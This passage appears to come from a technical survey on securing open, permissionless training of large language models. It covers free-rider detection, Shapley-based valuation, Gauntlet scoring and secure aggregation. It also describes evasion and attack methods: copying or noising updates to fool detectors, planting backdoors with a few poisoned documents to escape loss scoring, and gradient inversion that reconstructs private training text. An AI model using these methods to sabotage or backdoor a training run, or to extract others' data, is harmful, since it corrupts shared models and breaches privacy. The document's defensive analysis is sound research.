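Without outer momentum, this is the previous round's average update multiplied by the outer learning rate. Adding random noise keeps several free-riders from sending identical updates.

A free-rider that resubmits the last average update does little harm. In the run of 20, mixing it with 19 honest updates works much like a small amount of outer momentum, so it may even lower the loss. Lin and colleagues expected it to pass most tests that look for a drop in performance on held-out examples. A check on the update's length is more likely to catch it. If honest updates are at right angles to one another, the average of 20 is 1/√20, or about 22%, as long as one of them. To pass the check, the free-rider has to scale up the repeated update or add noise to it.

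*Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) analyses free-riders that send back the model they received, either unchanged or with noise that shrinks during training. Under simplifying assumptions about the shape of the loss, it proves that training still approaches, on average, the model that the honest workers would have produced alone. The result varies more from run to run when the free-riders claim to have more data, because FedAvg gives them more weight. In one test, five honest workers trained a small model to predict the next character in Shakespeare, alongside one, five or 45 free-riders. Final accuracy was similar in every case. With 45 free-riders, however, each round moved the model only a tenth as far as the honest workers' average would have, and the loss did not reach its minimum in a reasonable number of rounds.

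These free-riders mainly wanted a valuable model without helping to train it. In an open run that publishes its weights, anyone can have the model, so the motive is payment. Someone who is paid every round may not care how the model turns out, which undermines a common assumption in the literature that free-riders will stay in the minority because they need training to succeed.

Open runs can also make copying easier. Phones in a federated system never see one another's updates, but in Covenant-72B every worker downloaded the others' updates from cloud storage to compute the next shared model. A free-rider can wait for an honest worker to upload, then submit the same update before the deadline. The coordinator could prevent this by having every worker commit to a hash of its update before anyone can read the updates themselves.

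### Detecting fake updates

STD-DAGMM, the detector Lin and colleagues proposed, trains a neural network to compress each update to a few numbers and reconstruct it. It then flags updates that fit poorly with the rest, taking into account the reconstruction error and the spread of the update's entries. Reconstruction error alone was misleading. In one experiment, the free-rider had the lowest error of all 100 workers, probably because its update's entries varied so little that the network easily reproduced them.

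STD-DAGMM picked out a single free-rider among 99 honest workers, even when the free-rider sent back the last average with well-chosen noise added. When 20 of 100 workers were free-riders, no threshold completely separated them from the honest ones. All the tests used one small network for reading handwritten digits, and assumed that free-riders never train, that they do not cooperate with each other, and that the server keeps no history of updates.

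A worker that trains honestly at first and then stops violates the first assumption. Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, tested an existing detector, WEF-Defense, against such workers. Each worker sends the detector a table that counts, for every weight in one layer, how many local steps changed that weight by more than the average amount. The detector adds up the tables over all rounds, so honest early rounds can hide later cheating. When 30% of the workers stopped training after two rounds and began repeating the last change to the shared model, the detector's F1 score on handwritten digits was about 0.2. Using only the current round's tables did not improve the score.

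In Nakamura's alternative, S2-WEF, the server itself calculates the fake table that an imitator would submit, using the shared models it has already sent out, and looks for workers whose tables resemble the fake. It also compares the workers' tables with one another. The average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 combinations of dataset, attack and data distribution. Nakamura designed one of the five attacks, in which the free-rider invents a separate change for each local step to make its table look more natural.

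None of the five attacks copied another worker's current update, so these results do not cover copying, which public uploads make possible. A copied update came from real training, so a detector that looks for artificial numbers has no basis for rejecting it. The server can easily find an exact duplicate, but it still has to determine which worker copied the other, and adding a little noise to the copy hides the match from a simple comparison.

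Other methods score a worker by what it adds to the model. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes audits that compare a worker's past gradients with the model's improvement and reduce the influence of workers that contribute little. Such audits need a rule for dividing the improvement among workers whose contributions overlap.

### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

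Let v(S) be the reduction in loss when the coordinator applies the updates of a group S, and let N be the group of all n workers. The leave-one-out value of worker i is the improvement that would disappear without it:

v(N) − v(N without i)

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, imagines the workers joining one at a time and credits each with the improvement at the moment it joins. It then averages over all possible orders. Written as a sum over the groups S that do not contain i, it is

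φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the size of the group. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) recounts Shapley's 1953 proof that the Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties: the values add up to the total improvement; workers with the same effect receive the same value; a worker that never adds more than it achieves alone receives exactly that amount; and values from separate tasks can be added together. *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes the Shapley value as the standard measure in the field.

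The disadvantage of the Shapley value is the amount of computation it needs. For 20 workers, leave-one-out needs the value of 21 groups, while the Shapley value needs the value of all 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible groups. In the original definition, finding a group's value means training a model from scratch on only that group's data.

Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, avoided this retraining. In each round, their server applies different combinations of the updates it has already received to the shared model, measures the results, and computes Shapley values for that round. A worker's total is the sum over all rounds. To reduce the number of combinations, the server can sample random joining orders. With m workers and scores between 0 and r, the number of measurements that guarantees an error of at most ε with probability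 1 − δ is

m × (2r²/ε²) × log(2m/δ)

For 20 workers, an error of a tenth of the range and 95% confidence, this comes to about 27,000 measurements. But if the round's total improvement equals the range, the average worker's value is a twentieth of the range, which is half the permitted error. Reducing the error to a hundredth of the range would take 2.7 million measurements, more than the exact calculation needs. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee and sampling often does better, but it shows that with so few workers, exact Shapley values are not much harder to get than reliable estimates. For larger rounds, Wang and colleagues recommend group testing, which estimates differences between workers from the scores of random groups.

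*GTG-Shapley* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that measuring the rebuilt models' performance took about 98.5% of the time in a test with ten workers. The method skips rounds in which the shared model barely improved, and stops working through a joining order once the remaining workers can add almost nothing. It also controls which orders it uses, because a worker that happens to come late in most of them looks less useful than it is.

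When values are added up round by round, the same work counts for more in an early round than in a late one, because the loss falls fastest at the start of training. A worker also gets no credit for rounds it misses, even if its data is as good as another's. *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021) warns that per-round valuation can be unfair. Wang and colleagues found that rescaling each round's values to the same overall size made bad workers much easier to find, but the rescaled values no longer add up to the total improvement.

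Leave-one-out scoring takes less computation than the Shapley value and may be enough to find bad workers in an open run. When Wang and colleagues gave 20 of 100 workers some wrongly labeled images, the two methods identified those workers about equally well with IID data. The Shapley value did better only when the data distributions differed between workers.

### What each rule pays for copied work

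Suppose workers A and B send identical updates that reduce the loss by 6 units, whether the coordinator uses one or both. Worker C's update reduces the loss by 3 units regardless of which other updates the coordinator uses, so all three together reduce it by 9.

Under leave-one-out, removing A changes nothing because B's update is still there, so A receives 0. B also receives 0 and C receives 3, which leaves 6 of the 9 units unassigned. Under the Shapley value, A earns 6 in the half of the possible orders where it joins before B and 0 in the other half, so its average is 3. B's average is also 3, and C earns 3 in every order.

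If B copied A, neither result is satisfactory. Leave-one-out rewards neither the copier nor the honest worker, so a saboteur could use copying to drive honest workers out of the run. The Shapley value splits A's reward between A and B, and it encourages B to register again. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), which proposes a way for data sellers to share revenue, gives the example of two sellers with identical data. If one of them offers a second copy, its share under the Shapley value rises from a half to two-thirds.

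Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) proved in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that this is a general problem. They assumed that a contribution adds less value as the group grows, and that an exact copy adds nothing to a group that has the original. Under the Shapley value, a participant's total score then never falls as it adds copies, and approaches what its contribution would be worth alone. Under leave-one-out, a duplicated contribution scores zero. Under the Banzhaf value, a related rule that gives every group equal weight in the average, the first copy leaves the total unchanged and further copies never increase it.

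The last column below shows what happens if B adds a second identity, B′, with the same update. "Value alone" is the loss reduction from applying one worker's update by itself.

| Rule | A | B | C | With B′ added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 3 | A 0, B and B′ together 0, C 3 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 3 | A 2, B and B′ together 4, C 3 |
| Banzhaf value | 3 | 3 | 3 | A 1.5, B and B′ together 3, C 3 |
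| Value alone | 6 | 6 | 3 | A 6, B and B′ together 12, C 3 |

The Banzhaf value removes B's reason to add identities, but A still loses half its reward. Han and colleagues also showed that, under rules that resist exact copying, a copier gains very little by slightly altering the copies. Another remedy, which *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) attributes to earlier work on data markets, is to pay less for similar data. In an open run, that could penalise honest workers whose updates are similar because their data is IID.

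Because the two updates are equal, all of these rules treat the workers the same, whether or not B did the training. A coordinator that assigns the training text can check the updates for evidence that a worker trained on it.

### How Gauntlet scores workers

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced Gauntlet for runs that anyone may join. A validator scores the workers, and a blockchain called Bittensor pays them in tokens according to their scores. For worker i's update Δᵢ, the validator measures

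L(w; D) − L(w − βΔᵢ; D)

where L is the average loss, w is the shared model and D is a random sample of text. A positive result means that the update lowered the loss. The step β is smaller than the actual learning rate, because a single update is noisier than the average and a full step could raise the loss even if the worker was honest. *Zeno* (2018), an earlier defence against Byzantine workers, also ranked updates by such a score and averaged the best ones.

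This is the "value alone" from the table, so by itself it would pay a copier in full. Gauntlet's protection against copying comes from a second measurement. Each worker receives its own portion of text for the round, and the validator compares how much the update helps on that text with how much it helps on random text. It keeps a running average μ:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(improvement on assigned text − improvement on random text)

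The sign is 1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped less. If an honest worker passes 80% of these comparisons, its μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copier trained on neither sample, so it passes about half the time and its μ stays near zero. The same test should expose a free-rider that repeats last round's average. A server that trains on phones can use neither this test nor recomputation.

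The test records only which improvement was larger, so a worker could copy most of its update, add a few training steps on its assigned text, and perhaps pass. If the validator tests an unpredictable part of the assigned text, the worker has to train on enough of that text to affect the result. Lidin and colleagues did not report an experiment that combined copying with training in this way.

Raw loss scores vary so much from round to round that Lidin and colleagues use them only to rank the workers tested in the same round. OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, turns these rankings into a long-term rating. It works even when the validator tests only a few workers at a time. The final score is

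μ × rating

To set payments, the validator subtracts the lowest score from everyone's, squares the results and pays in proportion. Squaring favours a few strong workers over many weak ones. If someone's machines earn 10 points as one worker but 5 points each when split into two, the squared total falls from 100 to 50. This discourages splitting only if splitting lowers the scores. Two identities that each score as well as the original still earn twice as much, so the assigned-text test has to stop duplicates.

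The validator checks a larger group of workers for late, missing or wrongly formatted updates, and for models that have fallen out of step. Each worker sends two values from every block of weights, and the validator computes

(average gap between the worker's values and its own)/α

where α is the learning rate. In the first Gauntlet run, the shared step used only the sign of each entry in the combined update, so every round moved a weight by α. The result is therefore a rough count of how many rounds behind the worker is, and a worker fails if it exceeds 3. Every failure of any of these checks multiplies μ by 0.75, so eight failures in a row reduce it to a tenth. An idle worker can pass the synchronisation check by keeping its copy of the model up to date, so the check finds stale models but not free-riders.

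Before combining the updates, Gauntlet divides each one by its length. Without this, a worker could dominate the average by sending large numbers, even though the final step uses only signs. Unlike norm clipping, dividing by length also enlarges short updates. A worker that did little training can therefore have as much influence as one that trained for the whole round, unless its score is too low for it to be included in the average.

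### The 1.2-billion-parameter run and Covenant-72B

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model over 20,000 rounds. In each round, the validators tested five workers, and the system combined the updates of the 15 workers with the highest scores, giving them equal weight. The standard script had each worker process about 400,000 tokens per round, but workers could change it to process more text or use different settings. Gauntlet is designed to allow such changes and to reward workers who find a better procedure. Recomputation, by contrast, requires workers to follow a fixed procedure exactly.

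The finished model scored within half a percentage point of a conventionally trained one on three standard tests of common sense and science knowledge. In the first half of the run, its loss fell faster per round than the conventional model's, which suggests that some workers processed more text than the script required or tuned their settings. Tuning is risky because workers are paid for lowering the loss immediately, and a smaller learning rate often does that but slows later progress. The loss score doesn't show whether an improvement will last.

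The run shows that open participation and payment can produce a competitive model, but it doesn't show how many free-riders Gauntlet caught. In two controlled simulations, the rating rewarded a worker that processed twice as much text and penalised one that was three rounds behind, but neither included a copier or an attacker. Lidin and colleagues say that dividing updates by their length greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine workers, but they give no figures.

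They name two remaining weaknesses. Some malicious behaviour may not affect the scores, and a worker can do damage with a single bad update before its score falls. Equalising the lengths of updates limits this damage but does not eliminate it. If the validators tested five random workers each round in the 20-worker run, a worker would wait four rounds on average for its next test and would have a 5.6% chance of going ten rounds without one. The system also remained partly centralised, because the validator with the largest deposit supplied the checkpoints and the list of workers to combine, and all updates passed through a cloud storage provider.

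For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues kept the loss score, the OpenSkill ratings and the comparison between assigned and random text. An update that helped more on random text than on assigned text earned a negative score. They changed how they handled the length of updates, scaling each one relative to the median length in the round. Workers' shares of the text could overlap, so a copied update might sometimes have been trained on part of the copier's own assigned text, which would make the comparison less reliable.

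On average, 24.4 workers submitted updates in each round and 16.9 contributed to the shared model, which allowed at most 20 contributors per round. The difference of 7.5 is not a count of free-riders, because Gauntlet also left out updates that failed technical checks or scored poorly, and the system kept spare workers to quickly replace any that dropped out.

### Public test text and hidden behaviour

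Scoring is easier in an open run than in most federated learning. A server that trains a model on private records may have no suitable test data, and Nakamura considers the need for such data a practical drawback of several detectors. Even with a test set, workers whose data differs from it can look useless even when they supply something the others lack. The coordinator of an open run can draw its test text from the same pool as the training text, so the test is fair to every honest worker. It should choose the test text only after the workers submit their updates, because a worker that knew the text could train on it.

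A fair test of average loss can still miss a backdoor. Suppose the trigger appears in one test passage in a million, and the backdoor raises the loss on that passage by 5. The average loss then rises by 0.000005, which would be too small to distinguish from the variation between samples. If the trigger is a phrase the attacker invented, it probably won't appear in the test text at all.

Wang and colleagues found backdoor attackers with their valuation method, and the Shapley value worked better than leave-one-out. But the attackers controlled 30% of the workers and put 20 backdoored images into every batch of 64. That much poisoned data can reduce a worker's contribution to the main task, which is what the method measures. A worker that added only two poisoned documents per round would hardly reduce its contribution.

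Such a worker would also do nearly all of its assigned training. It would pass the comparison with random text, earn a good rating and probably be among the workers whose updates Gauntlet combines. A coordinator that audited only low-scoring workers would never check it, so coordinators should also audit some workers at random, whatever their scores.

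## Working out what updates reveal about training data

Gauntlet's scores measure an update's effect on the model. An update also contains information about the text used to compute it, and federated learning researchers have shown that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct that text word for word. This poses little privacy risk in an open run on public text, but a coordinator might use the same information to check which text a worker trained on.

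### Recovering one input by division

The simplest case is a linear layer with a bias, which takes a list of numbers x and computes each of its outputs as

yᵢ = Wᵢ·x + bᵢ

Here Wᵢ is a row of weights and bᵢ is the bias, a number added at the end. Raising bᵢ slightly raises yᵢ by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is the rate at which the loss changes with yᵢ. Call this rate gᵢ. Raising a weight has the same effect multiplied by the input it applies to, so the gradient for the whole row is gᵢx. As Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robbing the Fed*, anyone who sees both gradients can divide one by the other:

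x = (gradient for Wᵢ)/(gradient for bᵢ)

If x is (2, 5) and gᵢ is −0.3, the gradients are (−0.6, −1.5) and −0.3, and dividing the first by the second returns (2, 5) exactly. This works whenever gᵢ is not zero.

This division no longer recovers an input exactly when the batch contains two. Suppose the second input is (4, 1), with a gᵢ of −0.1. The weight gradients add up to (−1.0, −1.6) and the bias gradients to −0.4, so the division gives (2.5, 4.0), a mixture of three parts of the first input to one part of the second. Most later attacks are ways of separating such mixtures.

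### Searching for data that fits the gradient

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, treated the problem as a search. The attacker starts with random noise x′ and a random label y′, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them to reduce

‖∇ℓ(w; x′, y′) − ∇ℓ(w; x, y)‖²

where the second gradient is the one the worker sent. This recovered small images almost exactly, in batches of up to eight, and sentences from BERT, an early language model. The networks had random weights, and the team had changed the image classifier to make the search easier.

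In *Inverting Gradients* (2020), Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues compared only the directions of the candidate image's gradient and the shared gradient, and favoured smooth images. Their attack reconstructed single photographs from the gradients of a trained 152-layer classifier. Most reconstructions from a batch of 100 small images were unrecognisable, but a few were clear.

Text is harder to search for because nothing lies halfway between two words. *LAMP* (2022) alternates between making small adjustments and rearranging the words, and uses a language model to judge which order reads most naturally. It still performs poorly on batches, as the table below shows.

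*DAGER* (2024) replaced the search with a test of every token in the vocabulary. A language model represents each token as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden dimension. In the first attention layer, every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the lists for the tokens in the batch. If the batch has fewer than d tokens, these sums span only a subspace of the d-dimensional space. The lists for tokens in the batch lie inside this subspace, and those for other tokens almost certainly lie outside it. The attacker then uses the second layer in the same way to find out which sequences occurred.

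The method fails when the number of tokens reaches d. On GPT-2 (d = 768), it recovered 98% of the words in a batch of 32 short film reviews but only 3% in a batch of 64. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (d = 4,096), it recovered nearly everything in batches of 128. Larger models can therefore leak more. The attack also worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but only with one sentence at a time.

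Two attacks from 2026 go further. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates many candidate sentences, then picks the few whose gradients together best match the observed one. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by another worker, who sees only the average update and subtracts its own contribution. The attack finds some sentences, subtracts their gradients too, and searches what remains. In one test with 128 short sentences, the first pass found 51 and seven more passes brought the total to 100. The attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from batches with as many as 4d tokens, but almost none from much larger batches.

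| Attack | Model | Batch | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | Image classifier | 100 images | A few recognisable |
| *LAMP*, as tested in *DAGER* | GPT-2 | 1 short sentence | Word overlap of 73% |
| *LAMP*, as tested in *DAGER* | GPT-2 | 8 short sentences | Word overlap of 9% |
| *DAGER* | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 128 short texts | Word overlap of 98% to 99.7% |
| *DAGER*, as tested by Li and Li | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 16 long film reviews | Score of 32 out of 100 for matching words in order |
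| Li and Li | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 16 long film reviews | Score of 76 on the same scale |
| Shrikanth and colleagues | Pythia, 160 million parameters | 128 short sentences from four workers | 78% of sentences exactly |

Shrikanth and colleagues also report that the two earlier attacks recovered no sentence exactly in their tests, even from small batches. Although the models differed, this is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores in *DAGER*, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the results of their own attack.

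### When the server alters the model

All of these attackers follow the training procedure and only analyse what they receive. A dishonest server can also change the model before sending it out. Fowl and colleagues add a layer whose units each respond only to images brighter than some threshold. Subtracting one unit's gradients from its neighbour's leaves only the contribution of images whose brightness falls between the two thresholds. If there is only one such image, division recovers it exactly. They calculate that with 156 thresholds, the server can expect to recover more than half of a batch of 64 images.

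*When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) keeps the model's structure unchanged and rescales its weights so that a unit is likely to respond to only one example. The attack perfectly recovered more than 50% of photographs and more than 65% of film reviews from batches of 100. *Decepticons* (2022) applies a similar attack to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and it works even when updates from several users are combined.

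Phones have to trust the model the server sends, although *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that a quick statistical check of the weights before training would expose these attacks. Workers in an open run can do better by comparing hashes of their starting weights, which should be the same for everyone in a round, so a mismatch would reveal a version made for one victim. In Covenant-72B, workers computed the next shared model themselves from the published updates, so the coordinator had little chance to substitute an altered one.

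### What weakens the leak

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed the field and concluded that the practical danger is limited. In their tests on small images, reconstruction failed after two to four local steps. Geiping and colleagues had found that even 100 steps gave no protection. But that test used a single image and a learning rate so low that the weights hardly moved, which makes the update almost a multiple of the first gradient. Their attack also failed at a much higher learning rate.

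The text results fit this explanation. When a worker made 20 passes over the same 16 sentences (80 steps), *DAGER* still recovered 96% of the words. With ten passes, raising the learning rate fivefold cut recovery from 95% to 84%. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) also reconstructed images after several local passes, so local steps alone do not reliably protect a worker with little data.

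Some protections found in image models may not help a language model. Du and colleagues could reconstruct images only early in training, while *DAGER* worked about as well on GPT-2 after further training as before. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues found in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) that published attacks were impractical when workers update batch normalisation statistics, but language models generally don't use batch normalisation.

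Compression looks more promising, because open runs use it anyway. Zhu and colleagues found that dropping more than 20% of the gradient's entries stopped their attack. In one experiment by Du and colleagues, two-bit values were enough, and lowered the model's accuracy by no more than 5%. SparseLoCo does both, sending about 3% of the entries at two bits each. However, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) broke compression defences in *Learning to Invert* by training a network on similar data to reverse them. SparseLoCo also stores what it leaves out in an error buffer and sends much of it in later rounds, so some of the information may only arrive late.

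Enough random noise stops training data from leaking, but it can make the model much less accurate. Zhu and colleagues had to add noise with a variance of 0.01, which reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 76% to 45%. At a tenth of that variance, the accuracy was 73%, but the images still leaked. The newer text attack is more sensitive to noise, and every level that Shrikanth and colleagues tried reduced exact recovery to zero. Clipping had no effect because shrinking a gradient doesn't change its direction.

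### An update built from 30 to 500 steps

A worker in the imagined run trains on about 430 million tokens per round of 500 steps, or 860,000 per step. A 72-billion-parameter model has a hidden dimension of roughly 8,000. The number of tokens is therefore about 100 times the hidden dimension for a single step, 3,000 times for 30 steps, and more than 50,000 times for a full round. The best attack result so far is at four times the hidden dimension. Du and colleagues also consider the batches used to pretrain large language models, which can contain 3.2 million tokens, to be beyond current attacks.

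The optimizer adds another obstacle. AdamW divides each gradient entry by a running average that only the worker has, and the weights change a lot between the first step and the last. An attacker would have to guess the optimizer state and the order of the batches before it could calculate what any candidate sentence contributed. Even a list of the words used, the crudest leak, would reveal little here because 430 million tokens will include nearly the whole vocabulary.

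These are extrapolations from much smaller tests, but the gap is wide enough that recovering ordinary passages from a DiLoCo update looks out of reach for now. It does not look out of reach in a run that splits the model into stages, because workers send activations for a few passages at a time, before any averaging over a round. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025) describes an attack that uses activations.

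### When a worker brings its own data

When the coordinator assigns public text, adding noise to prevent leakage would damage the model for no benefit, and leakage is no longer a reason to use secure aggregation.

The literature becomes relevant again when a worker adds text that others are not allowed to see, such as a hospital's records or a publisher's licensed books. The risk is greatest after pretraining, when groups fine-tune the model on small specialist datasets, because batches are then small and the weights may change very little. Training only an adapter does not prevent leakage. *DAGER* recovered about 95% of the words from adapter updates to a Llama 2 model. Where workers can download one another's updates, as in Covenant-72B, any of them could attack a single worker's update, which is easier than attacking an average.

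A worker with private text could mix it into large batches of public text and take many training steps before each exchange of updates. This makes reconstruction much harder but does not guarantee privacy, because anyone can save the updates and try a stronger attack if one appears later.

### Checking which data a worker used

A coordinator has an easier task than a thief, because it can start from a particular text and ask whether the worker trained on it. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier attacks that did this with a classifier trained on gradients. The verification step used by Shrikanth and colleagues is a more exact version. For each different token in a candidate sentence, it takes the gradient g that the sentence would produce and the corresponding part r of the observed gradient, and computes

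β = ⟨g, r⟩/‖g‖²

Here ⟨g, r⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of g and r, and β estimates how much of g is present in r. If the sentence was in the batch, β should be about the same for all its tokens. The method accepts a sentence only if at least three tokens have similar values of β and one of them is near the end.

In tests with sentences of up to eight tokens, the method accepted no false ones. With texts of up to 96 tokens, a third of those it accepted were wrong, which is too many to justify accusing anyone. Those tests also involved far less text than a DiLoCo round. If the worker's 430 million tokens consist of 430,000 documents whose contributions to the update are vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity between one document's contribution and the total is 1/√430,000, or about 0.0015. The contributions of two unrelated pages of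 English could easily have a higher cosine similarity than that.

Testing a large sample of the assigned text together gives a stronger signal. For a small step, the fall in loss on a sample is approximately the step size times ⟨∇ℓ, Δ⟩, where ∇ℓ is the gradient on that sample and Δ is the worker's update. Gauntlet's assigned-data test therefore already measures how well the update matches the sample's gradient, without computing gradients.

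Neither version would catch a worker that adds two poisoned documents per round, because the coordinator has no copy of those documents to test for. The coordinator could try to subtract the assigned text's contribution from the update and examine the rest, but calculating that contribution means repeating the training, as an audit does.

The method suits a rights holder better, because a publisher that suspects a worker of using its books has the exact text to test. No one appears to have published a test of this on updates from an open run. In a useful experiment, a worker would replace between 0.01% and 10% of its text with known documents. The experimenters would then measure how often the method flags those documents, and similar ones that nobody used, after 1, 30 and 500 steps. Even a reliable match would need careful interpretation, because public web pages quote and copy licensed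 text, and the passage may have been in the data the coordinator assigned to the worker.

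## Deciding whether to hide individual updates

Secure aggregation guards against such leaks by showing the coordinator only the sum of the updates. A coordinator that uses it in an open run can no longer perform most of the checks described so far, because they require seeing each update individually.

### How the masks cancel

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, designed the standard protocol. Every pair of workers agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose workers A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1 for some weight. The mask is 10 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 5 for B and C. They send

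A: 4 + 10 + 3 = 17

B: 7 − 10 + 5 = 2

C: 1 − 3 − 5 = −7

The coordinator adds these and gets 12, the same as 4 + 7 + 1. In practice the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, and the masks are random over the whole range. A masked value by itself therefore reveals nothing about the original value.

Masks for a whole model would be too large for every pair of workers to exchange, so the workers exchange short keys instead. Each worker publishes one key and keeps a matching private key. Two workers get the same secret number when each combines their own private key with the other's public key, and nobody else can work out that number from the public keys. A pseudorandom generator then expands the number into one mask per weight.

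If C goes offline before sending anything, the coordinator gets 17 + 2 = 19 instead of 11, because nothing cancels C's masks of 3 and 5. To allow recovery, each worker splits its private key into shares in advance and gives one to every other worker. The shares are points on a random curve whose value at zero is the key. If two shares should be enough to recover the key, the curve is a straight line. For example, a key of 6 could use the line 6 + 2x, which gives shares of 8, 10 and 12 at x = 1, 2 and 3. Any two shares determine the line, but one alone is compatible with every possible key. When C drops out, the other workers send in their shares of its key, and the coordinator recomputes C's masks and subtracts 8 from the total.

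With this repair alone, a dishonest coordinator could pretend that C had dropped out, collect the shares of C's private key and unmask C's −7 when it arrived. Each worker therefore adds an extra mask of its own and distributes shares of that mask as well. The coordinator may request shares of a worker's private key or of its extra mask, but honest workers never reveal both for the same worker. For a run of 20 workers, Bonawitz and colleagues' formulas give a threshold of 14 shares. The protocol then survives six dropouts, and a coordinator that colludes with six workers still cannot isolate an honest update.

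### What masking costs

With 1,024 workers and about a million 16-bit numbers each, masking raised a worker's traffic to 1.73 times its unmasked level. Most of the increase comes from the extra digits needed to hold the sum. Dropouts add a lot of computation for the coordinator, because it has to recompute the masks that each missing worker shared with every remaining worker. With 500 workers and 100,000 numbers, the coordinator's computing time rose from 2 seconds without dropouts to 143 seconds when 30% of the workers dropped out.

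Later protocols reduced this overhead for large groups. In *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, each worker's overhead grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of workers, rather than in proportion to that number. This helps with thousands of phones but makes little difference with 20 workers. *FederBoost* (2020), which trains decision trees across large organisations, uses a much simpler protocol because it assumes that none of them will drop out midway.

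The worst drawback of masking for an open run is the loss of compression. SparseLoCo workers each choose about 3% of the entries to send. Under pairwise masking, if worker A sends a value for some weight and worker B does not, nothing cancels their shared mask, so every worker has to send every entry. For a 72-billion-parameter model with 8-bit values and 20 workers, a masked update would be 117 gigabytes, while a SparseLoCo update would be about 2.4 gigabytes if its size grows in proportion to the model. The coordinator could choose the same entries for everyone, but random selection of that kind raised the model's loss considerably in Sarfi and colleagues' tests.

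### What the coordinator can no longer check

Suppose B is hostile and sends 700 instead of 7. The coordinator gets a sum of 705, which is obviously wrong, but it cannot tell from the sum that B is responsible. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not check workers' inputs. They suggest repeating the round with different workers when the result is clearly malformed, but concede that a worker that merely doubles its values would be hard to notice. *SAFELearning* (2021) adds that the server in a federated system may have no validation data for testing the result.

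| Defence | Does it work when only the sum is visible? |
|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Only if each worker proves that its update is short enough |
| Median, trimmed mean, Krum | Not without costly cryptography or extra leakage |
| Worker momentum and other histories | No |
| Gauntlet's loss scores | No, since only the sum's effect on the loss is measurable |
| Audits by recomputation | Partly, but the auditor sees what the masks were meant to hide |
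| Tests of the new shared model | Yes |

Better cryptography cannot remove all of this conflict. Leave-one-out scoring needs the sum both with and without a given worker, and the difference between the two is that worker's update.

As a middle option, a coordinator could hide updates only within groups. If the 20 workers in the run formed five groups of four, the coordinator would see five sums and could compare them. But one hostile worker would spoil one of the five sums, and any three members of a group could work out the fourth's update by subtracting their own from the group's sum.

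### Proofs about hidden updates

Several systems let a worker prove that its hidden update obeys a rule. In *RoFL*, each worker commits to its masked values and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the update's length, or every entry, is below a limit. To shorten the entry-by-entry proofs, the coordinator can check only a random sample of entries, chosen after the workers have committed. If at least 0.5% of a bad update's entries exceed the limit, about 3,700 checks reduce the chance of missing it to one in a hundred million, whatever the size of the model.

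An attacker can avoid being caught by the sample by changing very few entries. *RoFL* argues that such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated, which is plausible for a backdoor but less convincing for sabotage. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) criticises another system for sampling in this way, because one entry with a huge value can ruin a model. The coordinator would probably notice such a value in the sum but would not know who had sent it.

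*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows more kinds of test. Each worker splits its update into shares, and the other workers jointly verify a proof that the update passes a public test, without seeing the update. The test can be a length limit or a comparison with a gradient that the coordinator has computed on public data. The protocol leaves out updates that fail and works as long as fewer than about a third of the workers are malicious. It cannot run Krum, which compares updates with one another. An earlier system, BREA, runs a version of Krum on hidden updates, but it reveals the distance between every pair of updates.

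*ACORN* concentrates on traffic. Its proofs cover a whole update at once, so they add almost nothing to what a worker sends. All three systems trained ResNet-20, an image classifier with 273,000 parameters, though on different hardware:

| System and rule | Time per round | Traffic per worker |
|---|---|---|
| *RoFL*, limit on length | 2,250 seconds (extrapolated), compared with 21 for secure aggregation alone | 36 times that of secure aggregation |
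| *RoFL*, limit on sampled entries | 131 seconds, compared with 21 | 24 times |
| *ACORN*, limit on length | 100 seconds, compared with 21 | 1.01 times |
| *EIFFeL*, various tests | 20.5 seconds for the protocol | 132 megabytes |

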